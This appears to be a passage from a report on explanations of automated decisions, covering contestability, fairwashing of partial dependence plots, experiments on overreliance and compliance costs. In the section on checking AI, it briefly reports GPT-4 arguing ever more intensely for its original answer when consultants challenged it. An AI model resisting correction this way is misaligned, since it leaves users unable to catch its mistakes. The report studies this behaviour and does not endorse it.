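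In their terms, a refusal can be wrong in two ways. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if the applicant's true data justified a loan by the lender's own standard, which is to approve when

p(x) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true data, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those data repays, and τ is the lender's threshold. The lender has only a record of x, which may contain errors, and a model that estimates p, so it can refuse someone who meets its own standard.

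Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €40,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved the same person with €40,100. Such a small difference should hardly matter, so one of the two decisions looks wrong. But the mistake may be the approval, so the applicant has found a fault in the model without showing that it affected them.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Under certain conditions, this proves that the model misjudges somebody similar to the applicant. Anchors finds facts that are enough to determine the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. If it found that a large salary was enough for a refusal, that would also point to a mistake about someone similar. Since almost every model makes mistakes,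 finding one doesn't oblige the lender to change its decision. The applicant's intuition can also be wrong. For instance, a lender is right to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently if only the older one can legally sign a contract.

A counterfactual may reveal even less about a complex model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes weak counterfactuals, which only give a change that would reverse the decision, from strong ones, which also guarantee that no smaller change would. It proves that weak counterfactuals provide no information about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can classify the cases in between in any way. Strong counterfactuals are informative because they also cover those cases. But most software looks for a close counterfactual rather than the closest, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so applicants will usually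 get the weak kind.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that an entry is false, and the model approves the loan once the entry is corrected. To find such errors, people need to see their data and try out different values in the model.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can give equally accurate models that disagree about an individual.
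- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce dated drafts of the essay, for example.

The disagreement between models gives a minimum for the chance of a mistake:

chance that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. A model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person, because 40 models are wrong if the applicant should be refused and 60 are wrong if not. The applicant could reasonably ask why one arbitrarily chosen model should decide. Even if all 100 models refused, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could all share the same mistake.

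Ordinary explanations do help when the data are wrong. If a counterfactual shows that an applicant would have been approved with a clean record, and the applicant can prove that they never missed a payment, they have all the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues require. Counterfactuals are much less useful when the data are correct but the model has misjudged the person, which is usually the case when a model is biased against a group.

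These results are about logic, so they don't show how often real appeals succeed. A field test would have to compare how many decisions organisations reverse when they give reasons and when they don't, and record who appeals. If the people a model disadvantages are less likely to appeal, successful appeals could correct many individual mistakes and still widen the gap between groups.

### Regulators and explanations that hide bias

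A regulator can examine a whole model instead of one decision, but often relies on explanations that the organisation supplies. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance and statistics, warned in a 2026 article for the Wharton business school that a company can make such explanations look neutral while its prices stay discriminatory. They draw on their 2025 research with Xin on partial dependence plots, which insurers commonly use to show how a price changes with one input, such as a driver's age.

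A program calculates the plot's value for age 20 by setting every customer's age to 20, leaving their other data unchanged and averaging the resulting prices. Some of the altered records describe people who cannot exist, such as 20-year-olds who have been driving for 30 years. The company can change the model's prices for these impossible customers without affecting any real ones.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers have been driving for two years and half for 30 years, and the model sets the following prices.

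| Customer | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Age 20, driving for 2 years | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Age 20, driving for 30 years (impossible) | €800 | €400 |
| Age 50, driving for 2 years | €800 | €800 |
| Age 50, driving for 30 years | €600 | €600 |
| Plot at age 20 | €900 | €700 |
| Plot at age 50 | €700 | €700 |

The original plot shows that younger drivers pay €200 more. The altered plot is flat, which suggests that age makes no difference, but a 20-year-old with two years' experience still pays €200 more than a 50-year-old with the same experience. Xin, Hooker and Huang altered a claims model in this way and made its plot look neutral on age, while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same.

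Other methods have similar weaknesses. LIME and SHAP also test a model on artificial data, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Slack and others on how to make both produce misleading explanations. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built misleading explanations by replacing sensitive inputs with acceptable-looking inputs correlated with them. For example, an explanation could list an applicant's postcode when the model had used race. Researchers call this practice "fairwashing". These studies prove that companies could deceive a regulator, but not that many do. A partial dependence plot can also mislead unintentionally, because any model may behave strangely for customers unlike those in its training data.

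Huang and Hooker advise organisations to examine what the model does to real groups of customers, for example by age band or location, and to treat plots as a reason to ask further questions. In the table, comparing real customers with the same driving experience would reveal the €200 difference in both versions of the model. The regulator would have to make this comparison itself instead of accepting the company's plot, and would need the customers' data and the prices they were charged.

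Explanations can still help a regulator who chooses what they must cover. In the credit-card simulation described earlier, a summary aimed at group differences eliminated the approval gap, but the regulator also set the summary's weights, so the explanation alone did not eliminate the gap.

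## Whether explanations earn trust that is deserved

When a lender starts explaining its model's decisions, applicants may complain less and loan officers may follow the model more often. Both changes suggest greater trust, but the model may not deserve it. Trust is deserved when people follow a system's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. If 80 of a model's 100 recommendations are correct, an officer who accepts them all repeats the model's 20 mistakes. Researchers call this overreliance. Trusting the model less isn't necessarily better, since an officer who rejected half the recommendations at random would make about 50 mistakes.

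Experiments on people affected by decisions mostly measure how fair or trustworthy a decision seems. Experiments on staff can measure how often staff follow right and wrong advice, so they are better evidence of whether the trust is deserved.

### How people rate decisions and reasons

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed letters from public authorities to a sample of 4,250 people that matched the German population in age, gender and education. The letters answered an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who had applied for a master's course. About half the participants saw letters with an official's signature, and the rest saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

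The researchers compared letters that gave no reason with letters that gave one of four kinds of reason. In the daycare case, the least informative reason was that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations". A second letter gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent has chosen. The other two added details of the mother's own case. One gave the cause, that her chosen centres were full, and the other gave a counterfactual, that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating across all three cases.

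| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Participants rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than human ones when given no reasons, but about 0.2 points lower when given a cause or a counterfactual.

Most of the improvement came from reasons with real content, but the empty reason also helped. The mother learns nothing from it, since a public authority must always follow the regulations. It had a quarter of the effect of a real cause when the decision was automated, and nearly half when an official made it. In the university case, participants rated an official's empty reason about as highly as a specific one. Participants also could not check whether the daycare centres were full, so a false claim that they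 were would probably have raised the ratings just as much.

A study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found similar results for court rulings. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined receiving an unfavourable ruling that a court had made with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

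The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected by the court. This supports the philosophical argument that giving reasons treats people with respect. But a general description of the AI discouraged appeals almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did, although it gives people no information about whether the court decided their case correctly.

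### Justifying a decision and praising the system

Some attempts to reassure people backfire. In an online exercise, Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler had nearly 250 people apply for a role they wanted. An algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm then accepted or rejected each applicant. According to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, which of the three decided made little difference to how fair people thought the decision was.

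The researchers told some participants that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This made decisions by a manager seem fairer, with or without an algorithm. When the claim was about an algorithm alone, participants rated the decision as less fair than when the researchers said nothing. Justifying the result did help, such as saying that the applicant lacked a qualification that others had. Dividing the participants by decision-maker, result and description left small groups, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

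Chao and Choi, who study organisational behaviour, found that people can be more willing to accept bad news from AI than from a manager. In six experiments, over 2,500 business students and working adults imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. In one version, a colleague had taken credit for their work. A manager or an AI system then decided for or against them. Participants considered favourable decisions fair whoever made them, but they considered unfavourable decisions fairer, and accepted them more willingly, when AI made them. They saw AI as less emotional and therefore more impartial. When the researchers reminded them that algorithms often reproduce human biases, AI lost this advantage.

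Henning and Langenbach's participants, by contrast, rated human decisions as fairer than AI decisions whichever kind of reason was given. The results may differ because people were comparing the AI with a different kind of human decision-maker. A manager in a workplace dispute may have favourites, so an unemotional system looks like an improvement, whereas people have less cause to suspect an official who applies the same rules to every application. The German participants were also judging decisions about someone else.

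Differences in stakes explain less, since giving reasons improved people's ratings both for court rulings and for less serious decisions about daycare places. Wording seems to matter more. The Kansas claim that an algorithm is unbiased and the Hong Kong reminder that algorithms can be biased both draw attention to bias, and both made people less favourable to AI. So a lender would do better to tell an applicant about the missed payment than to describe its model as fair.

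### Fewer appeals, or better ones

None of these four studies tested whether people trusted correct decisions more than incorrect ones. To do that, researchers would have to include some wrong decisions and see whether the explanations helped people notice them.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, from the MIT Media Lab, describes a study in which 300 people without medical training evaluated medical answers written by doctors and by a language model. Doctors had labelled some of the model's answers inaccurate. The participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. According to the trade publication DHInsights, they rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' even when the AI was wrong. The study tested answers to medical questions rather than explanations of decisions, but someone reading a fluent refusal letter faces a similar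 problem, because they usually know less about the subject than the organisation that sent it.

A fall in appeals doesn't by itself show whether explanations have helped claimants. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Without reasons, 300 claimants appeal and 30 succeed. The office adds reasons to its letters, and appeals fall to 200. If 20 of those succeed, the letters have discouraged wrongly refused claimants as much as everybody else. If 60 succeed, the letters have helped more wrongly refused claimants recognise the mistake and have saved others a pointless appeal. The number of hearings falls by the same amount either way, so the office would have to track successful appeals to know which had happened.

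### Written rationales for staff

Staff who use AI advice are supposed to catch its mistakes. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether written reasons help them do this. In an experiment run with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real entries to a health competition should reach the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

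Evaluators with AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the decision that GPT-4 recommended. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, separates factual criteria from criteria that require judgement. Explanations made no difference to how often evaluators followed advice about factual criteria. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a criterion that required judgement, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with an explanation. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators.

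The researchers judged these decisions by comparing them with the verdicts of human experts. In the 2025 paper, evaluators with either kind of AI advice did better than those without AI, and rationales added no benefit. The newest version is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, even when the advice was wrong. The researchers also found that rationales reduced "productive overrides", cases in which a person correctly goes against the AI.

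An organisation could easily miss this effect if it monitored only how often evaluators agreed with the AI. Okoone, a consultancy, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with either kind of advice, compared with 54% for those who had seen none. Rationales mainly changed the type of mistake, as evaluators let through fewer weak entries but rejected more of the promising ones. In recruitment or welfare, the same shift would mean more wrongly rejected applicants, whom explanation laws are meant to protect.

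The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, and nobody yet knows which of the ventures will succeed. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one might give better advice, but people wouldn't necessarily be more likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

Toning down an explanation's language may not prevent undeserved trust. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, gave participants an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation whose wording ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off when the wording became very persuasive, perhaps because participants found those explanations unconvincing.

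### Puzzles and law-test questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how people respond to right and wrong advice separately. Together, the two rates determine how accurate a person with AI advice will be:

accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice corrected)

Here a is the share of the AI's answers that are right. Correcting wrong advice means rejecting it and also finding the right answer.

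In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it without making them more accurate.

A second experiment assigned 100 students to five groups of 20, four of which had AI help. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI got six answers right and four wrong. Students who read a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers (about 13 of 80), while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% (30 of 80).

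The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. A test for differences in correction across the four groups with AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual limit of .05. If the type of help made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large in about 5.5% of such experiments. The two groups also had different AI systems. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the probabilities came from a network built for such puzzles, so the systems' mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

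According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was first titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and its abstract said that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. The revision of 18 August 2026 drops that claim and concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

The emphasis changed because of a third experiment, which involved 80 students and used ChatGPT-5's answers to logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Again, six of the ten answers were right. The table gives the results alongside those for the puzzles.

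| Task and support | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law test, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

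On the law test, students with AI explanations were better at both following right advice and correcting wrong advice, and deserved trust requires both. They were also the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60%. This is an unusually good result, since Cohen and colleagues note that people with AI advice often do no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The students still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

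The researchers suggest that a written argument suits a question that is also one, because a reader can compare the two line by line. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the law test, where the AI often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%. But the model and the explanations changed along with the task, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered most.

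Probabilities could also help an organisation decide which cases need a person. Cohen and colleagues reanalysed the puzzle experiment, using the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than in any of the real groups. They applied this rule only to existing responses, so it still needs a test with new participants.

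### When a reason is cheap to check

Whether people use an explanation depends partly on how much effort it takes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos discusses an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Participants could check the summary by reading the passage or by working through the explanation. Both took about the same effort, so participants tended to accept the AI's answer without checking it. Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

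A simple calculation shows why. A person has reason to check advice when

chance of finding a mistake × value of finding it > effort of checking

Suppose a loan officer thinks that one in ten of the model's refusals is wrong, and that finding a wrong one is worth 30 minutes of her time. She should then spend up to three minutes checking each refusal. Reassessing an application takes 20 minutes, so she won't do it. She can look up a stated reason like "missed payment on 3 March" in one minute, but checking "weak overall profile" means reassessing the application, so she will probably accept that refusal.

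A fluent explanation can also do harm. If it convinces her that only one refusal in 50 is wrong, then by the same calculation a check is worth just 36 seconds to her, and she won't look up the payment.

Some experiments fit this account. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heat maps that mark the suspicious part of an image in inspection tasks. Non-experts with a heat map overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those without one overruled 65.8%. The group with heat maps also followed slightly more of the AI's accurate predictions, 95.2% compared with 92.9%. Rudin objects to heat maps as accounts of a network's reasoning, but an inspector can still look at the marked spot and see whether it has a defect.

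In a small lending study, participants followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations when given an explanation they could not check. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that they followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on the inputs, and 70.9% with one that gave the predicted outcome of each choice. Participants could have compared the inputs with the application, although the input-based explanation made no measurable difference. A predicted outcome is another output of the model, and it can't be checked until the actual outcome is known.

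Explanations of medical AI advice can improve people's decisions or make them worse. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students and 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, but made the students' decisions worse when it was wrong. Because wrong advice was much rarer, explanations would lower average accuracy only if the loss in those cases exceeded about 17 points. But even when explanations raise average accuracy, they make students less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. According to DHInsights (2026), a newer study in *Nature Medicine*, in which family doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions, found that adding explanations to AI advice can do more harm than good.

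Asking the AI for further reasons is a poor way to check it. Walsh, writing for MIT's business school, describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to a problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intense GPT-4's arguments for its original answer became. Walsh advises organisations to train staff to check answers outside the chat. A loan officer, for example, would open the payment record instead of asking the model to confirm its answer.

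### Decisions with no single right answer

Some choices can't be checked against a record, because the evidence supports more than one answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, an experiment with 50 specialists in analysing cause and effect. Each specialist analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for the one chosen by a coin flip.

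The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Since both options were defensible, following the agent was not a mistake. The experiment also had no group that saw the agent's preference without its arguments, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed. But the experiment does raise a problem for laws that treat decisions differently when a person reviews them. A caseworker who has read the model's reasons for refusing Ben may write a sincere and well-argued letter that only repeats those reasons. A supervisor could not tell from the letter whether the caseworker had assessed the claim herself.

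Okoone suggests having reviewers record their own assessment before they see the AI's output. The office could then count how often caseworkers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, and whether those changes usually improved the decision. The health insurer described earlier goes further by having employees decide difficult claims without AI assistance.

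## What explanations cost to provide

Most ways of making explanations useful take staff time, for example when reviewers are asked to record their own assessment before they see a model's output. An organisation also has to pay for software, testing, records, appeals and legal advice. Some of these costs arise once, or whenever the model changes, while others grow with the number of decisions.

| Item | One-off cost | Cost that grows with volume |
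|---|---|---|
| Explanation tool | Building it and testing its fidelity | Computing time and delay |
| Staff | Training and standard letters | Writing, checking, answering questions |
| Records | Setting up logs | Storing and retrieving cases |
| Appeals | Setting up a procedure | Reviewing disputed decisions |
| Legal risk | Advice on what letters must contain | Correcting wrong explanations, compensation |

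### Computing time, records and staff

Many explanation methods run the model many times on altered data. Suppose the fraud-detection system described earlier needed 2,000 runs for each explanation, at one millisecond a run. An explanation would take two seconds, ten times the limit for the score and the explanation together. Explaining all 4.2 million daily payments would take about 97 processors running around the clock. But the system flags only about 3,900 payments a day, and a single processor could generate explanations for those in a little over two hours. The operator could block a suspicious payment immediately and produce the explanation afterwards.

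*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) draws on interviews with twenty finance professionals, some of whom discussed the costs of providing explanations. A bank developer said counterfactuals require "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A project manager at a bank that used AI on a small scale had seen no major costs from running explanations. Another project manager, at a bank that used AI on a larger scale, said managers there watched how many requests the bank's systems sent to the model.

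Storage costs little by comparison. If the fraud system kept 87 inputs and 87 contributions for every payment, at eight bytes each, it would need about two terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Recording everything that shaped a decision is harder. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* says that companies that connect to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or any later processing. Several suppliers may each hold part of the record, and they update their models. If a rejected candidate complains in autumn about a decision made in spring, the employer may not be able to tell which version made it. An explanation based on the current version could then be wrong even if the explanation tool works perfectly.

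Staff also have to translate technical output. One developer in the interviews showed SHAP charts to business colleagues, who were used to the weights in a simple formula and couldn't understand them. The developer had to sort the inputs by hand into those with linear, inverse or complex effects. A manager at an AI vendor described using language models for this translation, and an executive at another vendor stressed the need for constant manual checking.

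Explanations written by a language model need checking even if the model is rarely wrong. The best model in the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues got the direction of 98.6% of reasons right. If each letter gives three reasons and the mistakes are independent, about 4% of letters contain at least one reason that points the wrong way, or roughly 4,100 in 100,000. A person who spent two minutes on each letter would need more than 3,300 hours to check all 100,000. A program can compare each stated direction with the SHAP table at almost no cost.

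### Why volume changes the answer

If F is the one-off cost, N the number of refusals and c the cost of explaining each one, then

average cost per refusal = F / N + c

Suppose a lender with a black-box model can meet its explanation requirement in two ways. It can buy and test an explanation tool for €120,000 and then spend €1 on each letter. Or it can spend €6,000 training loan officers to reconsider every refusal without the model and write their own reasons. Each review takes 30 minutes, which costs €20 at the €40 an hour that the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses for staff in information services.

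| Refusals | Explanation tool, per refusal | Loan officers, per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €121.00 | €26.00 |
| 6,000 | €21.00 | €21.00 |
| 100,000 | €2.20 | €20.06 |

The tool becomes cheaper than the loan officers above 6,000 refusals. A small lender may therefore comply most cheaply by having people make the difficult decisions, while a large one will want to automate its letters. The officers may also approve some applicants whom the model refused, which the tool never does.

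Mistakes change the break-even point slightly. If 1% of the tool's letters are wrong and each costs €400 to correct, the average cost per letter rises by €4 and the two methods break even at 7,600 refusals. The larger danger is that a fault in the tool can put the same false reason in every letter until somebody notices, whereas a loan officer's slip affects only one. A single dispute can also cost far more than the decision was worth, as when Dun & Bradstreet spent years in court over a phone contract of €10 a month.

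### The European Commission's estimate

The most specific figure for the cost of complying with the AI Act is hard to trace. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems, but names no Commission document. The range doesn't match the 2025 staff document, in which the Commission summarizes its 2021 impact assessment. The summary gives a theoretical maximum of about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying some systems, for a total of about €17,500 at most.

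EU legislators have since acknowledged that late technical standards made the burden heavier than expected, in the preamble to the 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, published on EUR-Lex. The European Commission estimated from a survey of 44 companies that a lack of standards would add an average of 34% to costs. That would bring the highest total to about €23,450, still just below the bottom of the range Mills reports.

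Neither estimate gives the cost of explaining decisions. Mills lists risk management, checks on training data, human oversight, technical documentation and logs among the duties for high-risk systems, and some systems also need an outside assessment. The range applies only to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, which fits a medical device better than a recruitment tool. In the Commission's lower estimate, about €8,000 of the €10,000 is for documentation, traceability and providing information. That information is mainly for the organisation that uses the system, not for the person who is refused. The European Parliament added the right to an explanation in Article 86 during later negotiations, so the 2021 estimate cannot include the cost of answering requests for explanations under that article.

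The estimate also leaves out a much larger cost. Providers of high-risk AI need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose study supplied the figures, puts the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product, about the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have such a system and that counting it would be "misleading". Both sides have a point, since an established manufacturer would pay little extra, while a start-up with one recruitment tool might pay the whole amount. Like an explanation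 tool, a quality management system costs less per product or decision as a company grows.

### What finance professionals put first

Evite and colleagues interviewed people from banks, AI vendors, consultancies and a payment company between April and November 2025. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to defend the order. They used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyze them statistically, because the sample was small and hand-picked.

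Interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding then determined whether staff would use the system and could defend its results. Cost and speed limited what was practical. One project manager said that a project without a budget "will simply not fly". Another was happy to start a development job in the evening and collect the results the next morning, but customer-service staff would rather type an answer themselves than wait an hour for a model.

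Evite and colleagues reject the idea of a simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A bank can't gain accuracy by giving up an explanation that its regulator demands, because it would not get approval for the model. A clear explanation of a wrong result is useless, and staff ignore an accurate model that they can't understand. They call this a "trilemma" of accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding, though a trilemma normally allows only two of three things and these interviewees wanted all three.

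Once several models meet the minimum for accuracy and compliance, a bank again faces the two-way trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Some interviewees said they would accept some loss of accuracy for an output they could understand. A team at a bank in Asia, under lighter regulation, chose a black-box credit model that used data such as app logins and cash withdrawals. The bank's credit-card base grew by 40%, bringing in about $5 million in transactions. Two project managers at another bank said that European supervisors don't allow black boxes in its decisions, a stricter rule than any in the consumer laws described earlier. Whether a bank faces a trade-off depends partly on its regulator. Most of the institutions in the study were European. The interviews concerned explanations for staff, so they don't show how much banks would spend on better letters to applicants.

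### Two surveys of executives

Two larger surveys from 2026 appear to contradict each other. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports one for Sage, which sells accounting software. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* describes the other, by the research firm FT Longitude and sponsored by SAS and Microsoft.

| | Sage | FT Longitude |
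|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Over 2,000 senior finance decision-makers | 300 banking executives in 31 countries |
| What the AI lacks | Any explanation of its answers | Some transparency |
| What it offers | 99% accuracy | Better performance, return or liquidity than an explainable model |
| Result | 71% would reject it | 63% would consider it |

A person could consistently refuse a tool that explains nothing and consider one that explains somewhat less, especially since considering a tool doesn't mean buying it. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 34% would have had to give both answers. The Sage question also doesn't mention an explainable alternative that performs worse, so respondents could reject the tool without giving anything up, while the bank executives had a gain to weigh against the loss of transparency.

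The respondents also do different work. Someone responsible for a company's accounts must justify each figure to an auditor, so even rare mistakes matter. A bank can profit from a model that is often wrong about individual borrowers, as long as it is right more often than the model it replaces.

Sponsors can influence a survey's results by choosing the questions. Sage promotes "glass box" AI and benefits if customers pay extra for it, as more than half of the organisations in its survey said they would. SAS sells software for building and monitoring models, and Microsoft sells AI services. Both gain if banks want more powerful AI and worry about controlling it. The FT Longitude report supports both points, and 92% of its respondents said that at least one model at their bank ran outside formal governance. Neither survey recorded what executives bought. The cost experts in Hammann and Wouters's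 experiment did choose between models for a realistic task, and they usually gave up some accuracy for a method they could follow.

### Gaming, trade secrets and personal data

Disclosure itself can be costly if it helps applicants game their scores. Suppose the invented applicant learns that a short time at their address counted against them, and gives a parent's address, where they lived for ten years. The score rises from 360 to 430 and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. An applicant who learns about the missed payment and sets up automatic payments may also get a better score next time, but that improvement is real because automatic payments make another missed payment less likely.

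Whether applicants game the score or improve their finances affects the lender's profit. Suppose a repaid loan earns €500 and a default costs €5,000. If 100 people get loans by gaming the score and 20 default, the lender loses €60,000. If 100 people improve their finances and only five default, it gains €22,500. Gaming also harms honest applicants. When people overstate their years at an address, that figure predicts repayment less well, so the lender may give it less weight, and people who really have lived somewhere for a long time lose points. The lender could ask for proof of address instead, but that adds a cost to every application.

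An applicant learns less from one letter than from a published formula, but applicants can compare letters. The invented formula has four numbers unknown to an outsider, the starting value and three weights. If the letters include scores, as Colorado's draft rules would require for scores used as reasons, four applicants with suitably different records could calculate them all. Copying a black-box model with hundreds of inputs would take far more letters. Readable models are therefore harder to keep secret, which matters more to a credit agency that sells scores than to a lender that uses its own. The CJEU lets a regulator or court decide how much of a claimed trade secret a person may see, but that doesn't stop people from combining explanations they have lawfully received.

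Explanations can also expose other people's data. Some tools explain a refusal by showing a similar applicant whom the model approved. If that applicant is real, the explanation discloses their income and payment history, and in a small town the recipient may recognise who it is. An artificial example avoids this but may combine details that no real person could have. Someone could also request an explanation in another person's name to learn about their debts, so the organisation has to check identities before it answers.

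### What explanations can save

Some of this spending pays for itself. Suppose a broken data feed records everyone's time at their address as zero. The invented lender's average applicant would then score 380 instead of 430 and be refused. The lender's default rate wouldn't reveal the error, because people who are refused a loan can't default on it. A rise in refusals would show that something had changed, and a sudden run of letters citing a short time at the address would show where to look. One bank in the interviews checked its models every quarter for faults such as a dip in the input data, so an earlier warning could prevent weeks of wrong refusals.

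Explanations may also reduce disputes. If 5% of 100,000 refused applicants appeal and each review takes an hour at €40, appeals cost €200,000. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 4%, they save €40,000, a third of the price of the explanation tool in the earlier example. As with the benefits office's letters, this is a real saving only if the people who stop appealing had no good case.

Explanations may also reduce maintenance. Evite and colleagues refer to "hidden technical debt", the upkeep that accumulates behind systems that looked simple when an organisation installed them. Somebody has to maintain the data supply for each of the fraud system's 87 inputs. An explanation of the whole model can identify inputs that contribute almost nothing, and developers can test whether the system works as well without them.

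The largest claimed saving is in the time staff spend checking AI. According to Davison, finance professionals in the Sage survey spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs. At €40 an hour, that is about €24,000 per person over a working year of 46 weeks. The survey doesn't compare staff who have explanations with staff who don't, so it can't show how much of this time explanations would save. If staff checked less because they relied too much on the AI, an employer that measured only hours would also count that as greater efficiency.

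## How to choose between explaining, accepting some unfairness and stopping

An organisation that knows roughly how often its model errs and how much accuracy it would lose by requiring explanations can explain its decisions, accept that some outcomes will be unfair, or stop using the model. The choice depends partly on what "unfair" means. It can refer to individual errors, unequal error rates between groups, or unlawful discrimination, which an organisation is not allowed to accept.

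### What an organisation may accept

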